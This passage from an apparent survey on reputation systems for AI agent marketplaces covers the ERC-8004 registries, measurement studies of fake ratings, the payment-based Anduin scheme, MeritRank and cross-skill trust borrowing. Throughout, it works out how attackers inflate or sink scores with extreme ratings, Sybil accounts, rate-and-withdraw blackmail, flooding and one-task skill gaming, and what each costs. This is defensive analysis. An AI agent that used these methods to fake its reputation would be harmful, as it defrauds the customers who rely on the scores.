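The Identity Registry gives each agent a number, records its owner and stores a link to a registration file. This file is usually kept elsewhere and lists the agent's name, description and services. Owners can sell their agents. Feedback stays attached to the agent's number, so a buyer also gets the reputation the seller built up.

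The Reputation Registry stores the feedback. Each entry has a number, the rater's account and up to two tags for what the number measures, such as "quality" or "cost". The rater can add a link to a file with evidence, such as proof of payment, but the registry doesn't check the file's contents.

The Validation Registry lets independent checkers record whether an agent did a job properly, for instance after repeating the job themselves. Chain.Love's documentation warns that this part of the standard is still under revision, so for now agents have little besides feedback to judge each other by.

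Unlike on Moltbook, outsiders can't rewrite a rating in the registry. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), a guide to a website for browsing the registries, explains that only the account that filed a rating can withdraw it. But Chain.Love's registries are upgradeable and have an owner, who could presumably replace the program that stores and returns the ratings. The blockchain's log would still show the original entries.

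Anyone may rate an agent except its owner and approved operators. The registry enforces this by checking the rater's account, so an owner can get around the rule by opening a new account.

Earlier drafts had stricter rules for feedback. In the first version, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), agents had to authorise each customer's feedback when they accepted a task. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The draft acknowledged that authorisation only partly prevented spam, since a dishonest agent can authorise its own fake customers. In the public design discussion, also titled *ERC-8004*, one contributor argued that authorisation held back feedback without improving its quality, and asked the designers to drop it. The current version has neither the authorisation rule nor the limit on scores.

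Requiring the provider's permission gave some protection against bad-mouthing, because a provider had no reason to authorise strangers who had never hired it. Now anyone can rate any agent. But under the old requirement, a dishonest provider could have withheld permission from the customers it planned to cheat, much as sellers in the sensor marketplace can switch off ratings.

### 173,473 agents and 155,300 ratings

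Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected the registrations and feedback on three blockchains from the launch to 13 May 2026. The three were Ethereum and two chains with much cheaper transactions, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
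| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Few of the registered agents seem to offer anything. More than half of those on Ethereum had no registration file. Most agents on BSC had one, but 49,187 agents, almost all of them on BSC, shared a single description of a trading agent. Some of the bulk registration is harmless. Nookplot, a platform on Base, registered 6,975 agents and transferred nearly all of them to separate accounts. The researchers found no Validation Registry in use on the main networks.

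Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that a score must meet to be useful when some raters are dishonest:

1. The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. A minority of dishonest ratings can't move the score to wherever the attacker wants it.
3. Each rating comes from a real dealing that others can verify.
4. Manipulating the score costs more than the attacker can gain from it.

They applied these conditions to the simplest possible score, the mean of all of an agent's ratings, and it failed all four.

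### Adding up dollars, seconds and yes-or-no answers

The designers deliberately let raters decide what the numbers mean. A rater can report a quality score, a response time in milliseconds, or whether the agent answered. This freedom is useful because it also lets raters report measures such as an agent's revenue. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* argues that revenue figures help customers judge whether anyone really uses the agent, and that other programs can't easily calculate these figures from the blockchain.

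Averaging these numbers gives misleading results. Suppose an agent gets 95 for quality and 1 for "reachable", where 1 means yes. Both ratings are good, but their mean is 48. If a third rater reports revenue of $1,600, the mean rises to 565.

A reader can select ratings by tag, but this helps only if all raters use the tag in the same way. On Ethereum, the 19 ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4, but a quarter were 86 or higher. Some raters had apparently scored out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, all 2,946 ratings tagged "trade" were zero. These zeros could mean that the trades failed, or they could carry no information.

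Only about 1 in 160 ratings on Base fell outside the range from 0 to 100, and nearly all of these were revenue figures. A reader can easily discard them, but a 4 that means "very good" is much harder to spot among ratings out of 100.

Agents' scores on one blockchain barely correlate with their scores on another, which also suggests that the scores measure little. Among 159 agents with feedback on both BSC and Base, the correlation was 0.05. This is partly because nearly all of them scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, which leaves little variation to compare. But their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100, so a customer there would have formed a very different impression of some of them.

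### One false rating or thirty

The registry accepts any number up to a 1 followed by 38 zeros, positive or negative. This lets an attacker set an agent's mean to any realistic value with one rating. If the agent has *n* ratings with mean *m* and the attacker wants a mean of τ, the false rating must be

(n + 1)τ − nm.

For an agent with ten ratings of 60, a single rating of 390 (11 × 90 − 10 × 60) raises the mean to 90. More honest ratings hardly help, because the attacker can submit a more extreme rating. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would lower that mean to zero.

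A limit on each rating prevents this. If the highest possible rating is *c*, the attacker needs

n(τ − m)/(c − τ)

ratings of *c*, rounded up. With a ceiling of 100, that makes 10 × 30/10 = 30 false ratings to lift the same agent from 60 to 90.

Xiong and colleagues also recommend replacing the mean with a median or a *trimmed mean*, which leaves out the highest and lowest ratings. The median of ten ratings of 60 and one of 390 is still 60. An attacker must supply about half of all ratings to control the median completely. The table shows how many false ratings an attacker needs in three cases.

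| Honest ratings | Attacker's aim | Mean, no limits | Mean, 0 to 100 | Median, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 60 | Reach 90 | 1 | 30 | 11 |
| Ten of 85 | Reach 90 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Ten of 95 | Fall below 90 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Once ratings have a ceiling, the median is easier to manipulate than the mean in the first case. Eleven ratings of 100 outnumber the ten honest ones and raise the median to 100. The median is the weaker protection whenever the attacker's target is closer to the ceiling than to the current mean. It is much more useful in the last row, where it protects a good agent from bad-mouthing. One rating of zero pulls the mean from 95 to 86 but leaves the median at 95.

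Neither method helps much when an agent has very few ratings. Rated agents had an average of 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BSC, and an attacker can outvote two honest raters with three false ratings. Xiong and colleagues applied the formula with a ceiling of 100 to real agents, using only tags that raters seemed to score out of 100. On each blockchain, the median agent needed one more rating of 100 to reach 90, and between 68 and 88 per cent of agents needed five or fewer.

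### Ratings for agents that offered nothing

Almost none of the feedback came with evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. Xiong and colleagues found neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task in 98.7 per cent of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3 per cent on Base and all of those on BSC.

A rater may have dealt with an agent even if the feedback includes no proof, because the standard makes evidence optional. The researchers therefore also checked whether raters on Base had ever made the kind of payment used by x402, a system that lets agents pay each other in a digital currency tied to the dollar. Only 6.2 per cent of raters had, and they had filed 5.1 per cent of the feedback. Even these raters may have paid a different agent from the one they rated.

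Some of the remaining raters may have used free services or paid in another way. Others may run monitoring services, which can test whether an agent responds without buying anything from it. But these explanations can hardly account for all of the feedback, because about 41 per cent of the rated agents on Base had no registration file when the study ended, so they did not advertise any service in the registry.

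On Base, 770 ratings claimed a proof of payment, and 92.6 per cent of them came from raters the researchers suspected of being fake, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. Raters can write whatever they like in the payment field.

Genuine proofs can also be hard to verify. The researchers traced 669 payments that raters on Base had cited, and 668 had gone to a single account that holds money for many agents until they finish their jobs, so the payment itself doesn't show which agent received the money.

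### A quarter of a cent per rating

A rater pays only the blockchain's transaction fee. The median fee per rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base. On Base, P's 36 false good reports would cost about 10 cents. The five false bad reports against an honest provider would cost less than 1.5 cents, and the attacker would not have to buy anything from the victim.

To estimate what an attacker might gain, Xiong and colleagues added up the x402 payments that each agent on Base had received. Among agents with at least one payment, the median total was $0.70, which is 259 times the cost of a false rating, and the mean was $16.74. They counted only payments they could link to a single agent, so these agents had probably earned more.

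The ratio of 259 still exaggerates the profit from cheating. It compares the cost of one rating with everything a typical agent has ever earned, but an attacker gains only from the extra customers that a false score attracts, and may need more than one rating. The 30 ratings that lift a score from 60 to 90 would cost about 8 cents on Base and $1.65 on Ethereum. The attack is cheap on Base, but on Ethereum it would lose money, because a typical agent has earned only 70 cents in total.

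The low figures also mean that most customers have had little money to lose so far. Xiong and colleagues did not investigate whether false scores had caused any losses.

Cheap ratings that the rater can withdraw also suit the kind of blackmail that ENISA warned about, because the attacker can withdraw the bad ratings once the victim pays. The victim may still not recover completely, because QuickNode's website gives an agent a lower reliability score if raters often withdraw feedback about it. An attacker could therefore harm a competitor on that site by repeatedly filing and withdrawing ratings, even if no bad ratings remain.

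### Raters with the same first funder

A new account needs coins to pay transaction fees, and the blockchain records who sent them. Xiong and colleagues used these records to look for Sybil attacks. They identified who had first sent coins to each rater and traced the funding back to its origin. If A first funded B, and B first funded C, they put B and C in the same group. They also linked accounts across blockchains if the same address had funded them. They treated raters who shared an origin as suspected Sybils and recalculated the scores without their feedback.

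| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The flagged raters filed about 143,000 ratings. At the median fees, all of these together would have cost roughly $500.

Some agents had feedback from both flagged and other raters, so the researchers could compare their scores with and without the flagged ratings. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11 points, and by about 16 points among agents with a valid file and a service to sell. This looks like ordinary ballot stuffing to attract customers. On BSC, however, the flagged ratings had lowered scores by about 9 points, and on Base they had made almost no difference. Most agents on those two blockchains had no other feedback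 to compare.

The method can also flag honest raters. Many people get their first coins from an exchange, which may pay out withdrawals to thousands of customers from the same few accounts, so two customers who have never met would have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were smart contracts, but they don't describe excluding exchanges or estimate how many honest raters they flagged. The problem could be worst on Base, which the exchange Coinbase launched, because many users there presumably got their first coins from Coinbase. A company that gives new users a few coins for fees would also make its customers look like one person.

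On BSC, the raters' behaviour is convincing evidence that they were not independent customers, even without the funding records. One group of 20 accounts filed 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the feedback on that blockchain. Nearly three-quarters of their ratings were exactly 70, and they filed 6,295 of them within 24 hours.

The result for Base depends more on the funding records. The researchers' clearest example there is a set of 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a rating of 100. Of these accounts, 79 never made another transaction. But these 800 ratings are less than 1 per cent of the feedback on Base, so they are weak evidence about the other flagged raters.

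The funding rule alone would also have missed this group, because its coins came through a smart contract. The researchers found the group by tracing who operated the contract. An attacker who knows the rule could fund accounts through contracts, or withdraw each account's coins from a large exchange. If the rule exempted exchanges to spare honest customers, it would also exempt the attacker's accounts.

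### Leaving the filtering to others

In the later 2025 draft, ERC-8004's designers describe their contribution as making feedback public in a common format. They expected other services to work out which raters deserve trust and to do the more complex scoring outside the blockchain, and they never meant the mean of all ratings to serve as a score.

The registry's one tool against fake feedback is its summary function, which averages an agent's ratings from a list of raters that the reader must supply. The documentation of *erc8004 0.4.0*, a library for developers, describes this requirement as protection against Sybil attacks and spam. A reader who lists ten trusted raters can ignore any number of fake ones. EigenTrust similarly starts from a few pre-trusted peers.

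But the registry can't make readers choose raters carefully. Another function returns all the accounts that have rated an agent, and a careless program could pass this whole list to the summary function. If a reader counts only trusted raters, those raters will seldom have dealt with the agent in question. The average rater on Ethereum had rated 2.5 agents, so a list of 100 such raters would cover at most 250 of the 32,343 agents there.

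EigenTrust avoids this by passing trust from one rater to the next, which works only if the raters have ratings themselves. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis posted on an Ethereum research forum, found that ordinary accounts file most of the feedback and that agents rarely rate each other. The chain of trust would therefore usually end after one step.

QuickNode's website is one of the outside services the designers had in mind. It ignores values outside 0 to 100 and counts only certain tags, so the rating of 390 would have no effect. In QuickNode's *Reputation formula (v1.3)*, feedback counts for half of an agent's score, resistance to Sybil attacks for a fifth, and validation and reliability for the rest. The Sybil part penalises feedback from accounts with little history.

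On blockchains without a Validation Registry, the formula spreads the validation weight over the other three parts. Suppose an agent's ratings are all 100 but come from brand-new accounts, giving it 100 for feedback, 100 for reliability and 0 for Sybil resistance. Its overall score would still be 76. Customers who look at the separate parts would see the zero for Sybil resistance, but a program that checks only the total might miss it. An attacker could also prepare accounts months in advance and give them a history of cheap transactions.

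Xiong and colleagues reply that the systems for rating the raters do not exist yet, and that outside services have to rely on the same unverified feedback as everyone else. The second objection is stronger. Some services already do their own scoring, including Helixa, which ignores the registry's mean when it scores agents on Base. But if Helixa or QuickNode removed every rating that the researchers flagged, 87 per cent of the rated agents on Base would have no feedback left. Better filtering can expose a fake reputation, but customers would still not know how the agent performs.

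### Could a flood block the scores?

New ratings can't push old ones out of the registry, although they could on a watchtower market's storage node once it was full. A flood of ratings might still do harm if it made an agent's ratings too slow or expensive to read, but the specification doesn't settle whether this can happen.

The later 2025 draft describes functions that return all of an agent's feedback, or all of its raters, in a single reply, with no option to fetch the results a page at a time. This would be a concern if each reply took more work as ratings accumulated, but the draft specifies neither the work needed for a read nor a limit on the number of ratings.

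Readers can request feedback from selected raters only, which should keep out a flood of ratings from unknown accounts. A selected rater could still flood the results, because the registry lets one account rate the same agent any number of times. One rater on Base had filed 1,181 ratings of a single agent.

Services that copy the whole record have to process every fake rating before they can discard it, just as security companies had to scan the empty packages on npm. At Base's median fee, a million ratings would cost an attacker about $2,700.

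### Proposals for the next version

Xiong and colleagues sent their main findings to the standard's designers and took account of their response in revising the paper, most recently in October 2026. They recommend six changes:

1. Define a single test for whether an agent is live, and hide agents that fail it from search results.
2. Fix a unit and a range for each tag, and create one standard tag for an overall rating.
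3. Offer a safer summary that uses a median or trimmed mean and limits how much each rater can contribute.
4. Require evidence of a dealing, or at least report how many ratings have it.
5. Make influence over a score cost more when more money depends on that score.
6. Provide a standard filter that groups raters by who funded them or by a verified identity.

The second change would be fairly easy, and the Nuwa project has already started on it. Its version of the registry limits all ratings to between 0 and 100. This would stop attacks that use a single huge number, but only for readers who use that version.

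Requiring evidence would remove ratings of agents that nobody has hired, but an owner could still hire their own agent through a second account, since the payment would come back to them. Xiong and colleagues suggest that ratings could be given more weight when the rater has paid more. This is the idea behind Anduin, a system that rates agents by who has paid them.

The funding filter could create a new problem if the registry limited the combined influence of accounts with the same funder, because all customers of one exchange might share a single limit. An attacker could withdraw coins from that exchange and use up most of the limit with false ratings, leaving honest customers with almost no influence. Verified identities would avoid this problem but require an issuer.

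Making ratings more expensive would also affect honest raters. One false rating can lift the median agent to 90, so a rating would have to cost more than 70 cents to exceed what a typical paid agent on Base has earned in total. Few customers would pay that to review a service that may have cost them a few cents.

A deposit that honest raters get back would be easier to accept. Xiong and colleagues suggest that raters could lose their deposit if someone successfully disputes the rating. In the design discussion, another contributor proposed taking deposits from the agents instead, and destroying part of an agent's deposit if a majority of independent judges upheld a complaint. Both schemes need judges who can find out what happened between two strangers, and who are not accounts that either party controls.

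## Anduin: rating AI agents by who has paid them

A blockchain records who paid whom, but it can't show whether a provider did its job well. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rating system that uses those payments in place of feedback. To judge a stranger, an agent starts with the providers it has already paid, looks for their other customers, and checks whether those customers also pay the stranger. Two agents can therefore see different scores for the same provider. This is deliberate, because a rule that treats every identity alike can't withstand fake ones.

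### Why copying the network works

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves the theorem that Prost cites. It shows that a Sybil attacker can defeat a symmetric rule by copying the whole network, because the attacker then owns a copy of the top-scoring agent that no other agent outscores. The only symmetric rules that avoid this are trivial ones, such as giving everyone the same score.

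Attackers rarely need to copy the whole network. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) gives a stronger version of the theorem, which says that no symmetric rule is safe even if the attacker can add only one identity. PageRank is symmetric, so it fails. EigenTrust breaks the symmetry with a list of pre-trusted peers, because a fake copy of a listed peer isn't on the list.

Measuring trust outward from one agent, B, also breaks it. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which such rules, based on paths or flows of trust, are Sybil-proof.

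### A thousand fakes behind two links

One such rule uses *maximum flow*. Each link is like a pipe whose width is how much one agent trusts another. A stranger's score is the most water B could send to it through all the pipes at once.

Suppose B trusts A with 10 and C with 6. A trusts the attacker, M, with 3, and C trusts M with 2. B can send 3 units to M through A and 2 through C, so M scores 5. M then creates 1,000 fake identities, and each vouches for M with a trust of one million. M's score is still 5, because every unit that reaches M or its fakes must pass through the two links that honest agents gave M. To score higher, M must earn more trust from honest agents.

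This makes maximum flow *value-Sybilproof*, meaning that no fake identity can score more than the attacker could under one name. According to Loiseau, it isn't *rank-Sybilproof*, because an attacker can still use a fake identity to overtake a rival. Suppose an attacker, M, scores 5 and a rival, W, scores 8, of which 5 comes through M and 3 from elsewhere. M splits into two identities. One keeps all the incoming trust, while the other keeps the link to W but has no trust to pass on. W drops to 3, and M overtakes W because it still scores 5. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes maximum flow as having both properties, but this example contradicts that.

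Loiseau lists PathRank, which ranks agents by the length of their shortest path from B, as safe in both senses. An agent on a rival's shortest path is closer to B than the rival, so it gains nothing by cutting the path.

Stannat and colleagues point out a more serious weakness of maximum flow. The rule calculates each score separately, so M can pass the same 5 units to each of its fakes. M and its 1,000 fakes then have 5 each, or 5,005 in total. If the honest providers score 100 in total and B chooses a provider at random in proportion to the scores, M's chance of getting the job rises from about 5 per cent to 98 per cent.

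### From a buyer's own payments to a stranger

Ramji and colleagues work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar that agents use for most x402 payments. They collected 157 days of x402 payments, from 23 March to 26 August 2026. The data cover 66 million payments from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers on 16 blockchains. The payments total only $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

Anduin turns the payments into a network with buyers on one side and providers on the other. The width of each link is the amount the buyer paid the provider in the last 90 days. A path from buyer B to an unknown provider X has three steps:

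1. B has paid a provider, K.
2. Another buyer has also paid K. Ramji and colleagues call this buyer a *co-user*.
3. The co-user has paid X.

Suppose B has spent $4 with K. One co-user has spent $8 with K and $8 with X, and another has spent $1 with each. The paper gives three ways to compute a score for X from these amounts.

The strictest measure is the maximum flow from B to X. All of the flow has to pass through B's own $4 link to K, so X scores 4. X can never score more than B has spent with all its known providers. This is a strong guarantee, but it makes many scores equal. If ten unknown providers all reach the limit of 4, B can't tell which is best.

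The second version lets each co-user draw on B's $4 separately. The larger customer contributes 4, the smaller one contributes 1, and X scores 5. The formula is

score of X = Σ min(overlap with B, amount paid to X),

where the sum runs over the co-users. A co-user's overlap is the smaller of its own and B's spending at each known provider, added up over those providers.

The third version, called *amplified flow*, multiplies B's link to K by the number of K's customers who have also paid X. Here that gives 2 × 4 = 8. The larger customer can use all of this, so X scores 8.

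In all three versions, a Sybil attacker has to spend money to raise its provider's score. It can create any number of fake buyers, and their payments to its own provider cost only transaction fees because the money comes back. But a fake buyer becomes a co-user only by paying one of B's known providers, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends *m* dollars this way can't give its provider a score above *m*, however many identities it uses. One fake buyer who pays K $100 achieves no more than 100 fake buyers who pay $1 each.

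Simpler methods lack this protection. If B counts the co-users who have paid X, a fake buyer who gives K one cent counts as much as a real customer who gives it $1,000. If B instead adds up what the co-users have paid X, an attacker who owns X can inflate the total by having a single fake buyer pay K a cent and then send X a large sum.

### What the attacks cost and what the ratings predict

The researchers calculated scores from payments made in the 90 days before 21 June, then checked which providers the buyers paid in the next 30 days. Of the 136,646 buyers in the data, only 3,656 paid anyone in that period. The test group was the 813 of these who bought from a provider that was new to them and already had at least two customers. For each buyer in the group, Anduin ranked an average of 381 providers new to that buyer, and the researchers recorded how often it ranked the buyer's choice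 first.

To calculate the cost of an attack, they added a fake provider to the same data and allowed its owner any number of fake buyers. They then calculated the least the owner would have to spend to reach a given position on the lists of all 813 buyers, assuming a fee of 1.7 cents per transaction, which is more than the median payment. The table shows the results when the link widths include these fees.

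| Ranking method | Buyer's actual choice came first | Cost of first place | Cost of top 5 | Cost of top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of payments | 3.7% | $217,539 | $7,350 | $310 |
| Number of co-users | 23.2% | $358 | $138 | $50 |
| Amount co-users paid | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Anduin, maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $2,420 | $898 |
| Anduin, separate co-users | 20.0% | $4,330 | $1,420 | $494 |
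| Anduin, amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,661 | $554 |

The paper's main security result is that manipulating the amplified rating costs 20 per cent of the buyers' spending. An attacker would need $8,259, or about $10 per buyer, to come first for all 813 buyers, who had spent $41,331 between them in the 90 days. The attacker doesn't have to pay for each buyer separately, because money spent at a popular provider creates paths to all of that provider's customers. The 813 buyers accounted for only about 1 per cent of all spending in the period, so the 20 per cent figure is weak evidence of what it would cost to mislead the whole market.

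The 23-fold figure compares the same $8,259 with the $358 needed when B counts co-users, a standard way to recommend products, similar to "customers who bought this also bought". The advantage is smaller for lower positions, at about 12-fold for the top 5 and 11-fold for the top 25. It is larger if the attacker targets only the biggest buyer, who had spent $12,612. Coming first for that buyer costs $1.86 under co-user counting and $291 under amplified flow, more than 150 times as much.

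But $291 is only 2.3 per cent of the $12,612 this buyer spent. An attacker that delivered nothing would profit by capturing one-fortieth of the buyer's next $12,612. To profit from attacking all 813, it would need to capture more than a fifth of their spending. The top tenth of the group did 91 per cent of the spending, so an attacker would do better to target the biggest spenders.

These costs also include everything the attacker pays honest providers, even though it receives data or computing in return. The attack costs less if the attacker needs these services anyway or can resell them.

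Ranking providers by number of payments rarely puts the right one first, and from the top 10 down it is cheaper to attack than amplified flow. First place looks very secure, because the leading provider had so many payments that overtaking it would take 12.8 million transaction fees.

Maximum flow also predicts badly, mostly because of ties, which affected 78 per cent of buyers. The amplified version is almost as accurate as counting co-users. Given a buyer's actual choice and a random provider from the list, amplified flow ranked the actual choice higher 87 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for co-user counting. Anduin's advantage is therefore its resistance to attack, since its accuracy is similar.

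The paper also reports a success rate of 23.6 per cent for a version of amplified flow that uses the logarithm of each amount, so that one very large payment doesn't dominate. This is slightly above the rate for co-user counting. The paper gives no attack costs for this version, but they would probably be lower, because the logarithm shrinks large payments much more than small ones and an attacker can split its money among many fake buyers.

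### A payment is not a good review

In the opening example, agent A paid P to convert a file and got garbage. Under Anduin, A's payment raises P's score with other customers of the providers that A uses. Each of P's 14 unhappy customers would raise its score as much as each of its 6 happy ones if they had all paid the same amounts. The test misses this problem because it measures whether a rating predicts the next purchase. If B hired P and got garbage too, the test would still count a high rating for P as a success.

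Repeat purchases are better evidence, since few customers return to a provider that cheated them. But 51 per cent of the buyer–provider pairs in the data had only one payment. Ramji and colleagues also tried measuring each link by the number of different days on which the buyer paid. This gave the best predictions, ranking the buyer's actual choice first 25.5 per cent of the time. It also slows attackers down, since a fake customer needs about a month to pay on 30 different days. The researchers left this version out of their main cost comparison because they could not put a price on waiting.

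Anduin has no negative ratings, so customers can't warn each other about a provider that earns a high score through good service and then starts cheating. The provider's old payments count towards its score for up to 90 days, and payments from its new victims count too. A 30-day window would remove old payments sooner, and in the test it ranked the right provider first slightly more often, at 24.7 per cent. However, it left the buyer's actual choice off the list 17 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the 90-day window.

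The proof that a score costs at least as much as it is worth doesn't cover this strategy. It assumes that no honest co-user has paid the attacker's provider, on the grounds that such payments reflect genuine service. It also assumes that the attacker owns none of the providers B already knows.

B can break the second assumption with one bad purchase. Suppose B once spent $1 with a dishonest provider, D, whose owner also runs X. The owner creates 1,000 fake buyers, and each pays $1 to D and $1 to X. The owner gets all the money back except about $34 in fees. Under maximum flow, X scores at most 1, because B's link to D has a capacity of only $1. Under the two relaxed versions, each fake buyer can reuse that $1, so X scores 1,000. B could reduce the danger by removing a provider from its list of known providers after a bad experience, but Anduin has no such step.

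A new buyer that has never paid anyone has no paths, and a new provider has no score until a co-user buys from it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a list of approved providers, which somebody has to choose. One purchase is then enough to create a buyer's first paths. Agents that share a wallet also share a history, which mixes the preferences of different buyers.

### Limiting the total instead of each score

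Ramji and colleagues calculated the cost of promoting one fake provider, but an attacker could promote ten. Each fake buyer would pay all ten, reusing the same money. Anduin calculates each score separately, as maximum flow does for M's fakes, so all ten would get the score that first place requires. The attacker would fill the top ten places for roughly the price of one, plus some transaction fees. A buyer that compared several top-ranked providers would find only the attacker's.

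In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) try to limit the total that an attacker's identities can gain. They start from the conjecture that a reputation system can have at most two of three properties: working without trusted parties, resisting Sybil attacks, and covering any kind of contribution. Systems that rely on a trusted party to check identities lack the first, those that accept ordinary feedback from strangers lack the second, and those that count only what a computer can verify, such as computing work or payments, lack the third. Anduin belongs mainly in the third group because its protection comes from measuring only spending.

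MeritRank keeps ordinary feedback and accepts that attackers will gain something from fake identities. It aims to keep this gain below a fixed multiple of the reputation that they earned honestly. It can use scores based on random walks, like EigenTrust's, but starting from a chosen agent. It makes several changes:

- As in EigenTrust, each agent has a fixed amount of trust to share out, so 1,000 fakes supported by M have to share what a single fake would have received.
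- At each step, the walk stops with probability α. This limits an attacker who arranges its fakes in a long chain. With α = 0.4, the first fake gets at most 0.6 times M's score, the second 0.36 times, and so on. Even an endless chain adds only 1.5 times M's score.
- If nearly all walks to an agent pass through one other agent, MeritRank multiplies its score by (1 − β). With β = 0.5, fakes that depend entirely on M lose half of their scores.

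These rules also affect honest agents. The second rule lowers the scores of honest agents far from the starting point. The third penalises a good newcomer that has a single well-connected customer, because the newcomer's position in the network looks much like that of a fake.

Nasrulin and colleagues tested the rules on three years of posts, likes and votes by 2,057 users of the forum of MakerDAO, a cryptocurrency organisation. Each simulated attacker was one of the ten users with the highest reputation and added new fakes every week. Both the α and the β rule limited the attacker's gain, and together they worked better than either alone. Scores based on random walks resisted the attacks better than scores based on maximum flow.

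The β rule changed the users' scores less than the α rule did. Nasrulin and colleagues infer that the β rule loses less information. But they compared the new scores only with the old ones, so the test doesn't show which scores better reflected what people had contributed.

They also tried making old reputation fade over time, but this helped the attackers, because honest users' older contributions lost value while the attacker could create fresh identities every week. A shorter window in Anduin could have a similar effect. It would force an attacker to pay again sooner, but it would also remove old payments that help honest providers stay ahead of the attacker.

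### Trust earned on another task

An agent that is excellent at one task may be useless at another. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study systems that give each agent a separate score for each skill. Such systems often have few results per skill, so they also use results from related skills and give them less weight. With one related skill, the score is

(n₁s₁ + βn₂s₂) / (n₁ + βn₂).

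Here *n*₁ is the number of times the agent has tried the skill being scored, and *s*₁ is its average result, from 0 to 1. The corresponding numbers for the related skill are *n*₂ and *s*₂. The weight given to the related results is β, which is unrelated to the β in MeritRank. Suppose an agent has averaged 0.75 in 4 phone tasks and 0.9 in 20 note-taking tasks. With β = 0.1, its score for phone tasks is (3 + 1.8)/(4 + 2), or 0.80.

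This borrowing of results helps when agents have different strengths, agents good at one skill tend to be good at related ones, and data is scarce. In one simulation with a single result per skill, it reduced the average loss due to choosing the wrong agent from 0.176 to 0.107. The benefit disappeared as results accumulated.

Now suppose an agent has never tried a phone task and has completed one note-taking task perfectly. Its score for phone tasks is

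(0 + 0.1 × 1 × 1) / (0 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.

The low weight has no effect, because there is no other result to weigh the borrowed one against. FIRE has the same flaw when a stranger's only information about a provider is the provider's own references. Here the agent doesn't need to lie or forge anything, so signatures and receipts don't help.

Xia and Wang tested this attack with published results for 14 agents on 168 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which AI agents operate simulated apps. Agents that did well at note-taking usually did well at phone tasks too, with a correlation of 0.86, so borrowing evidence from one skill to rate the other seemed reasonable. They then added an attacker with a perfect note-taking record and no ability to do phone tasks. It took over the phone tasks, and the loss compared with choosing the best agent rose from 0 to 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.

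The attack also distorted a test of whether separate scores for each skill are worth using. Separate scores improved results by 0.19 without the attacker, but appeared to make them 0.06 worse when the overall scores included the attacker's perfect note-taking record.

Three defences failed. Limiting the number of note-taking tasks that count didn't help, because the attack needs only one. Capping the part of a rating borrowed from another skill had no effect at the weight tested. Allowing borrowing only between skills that really go together also failed, because the two skills used in the attack do go together. A detector recognised every attacker, but this only helps if the system acts on the warning.

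The successful defence borrows results only for agents that have tried the skill at least once. It reduced the loss to zero, but an attacker can get around it by trying one phone task and failing. With 64 perfect note-taking tasks, the attacker's score is then 6.4/7.4, or 0.86, which was enough to take over again. After two failures, 64 tasks, the most that Xia and Wang tried, were not enough, but by their formula 128 would bring the score back to 0.86.

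An attacker that completes a single phone task, perhaps by secretly paying a better agent to do it, avoids this cost. It then has a perfect score for phone tasks without borrowing anything. The rule also gives honest agents no credit for related work before their first attempt, so they may never get the chance to make one.

A simple improvement would be to base ratings on the beta reputation score, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record. A single perfect note-taking task would then give a phone score of 1.1/2.1, or 0.52, instead of 1. An attacker could still reach a high score, but would need many more tasks.

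Anduin doesn't rate a provider's skills separately, because a payment record shows the amount and the provider's address but not how well the provider did each task. A provider could sell thousands of accurate weather readings for a cent each and then offer expensive legal research from the same address. Its weather customers would give it a path to new buyers, even if none of them had bought its research.
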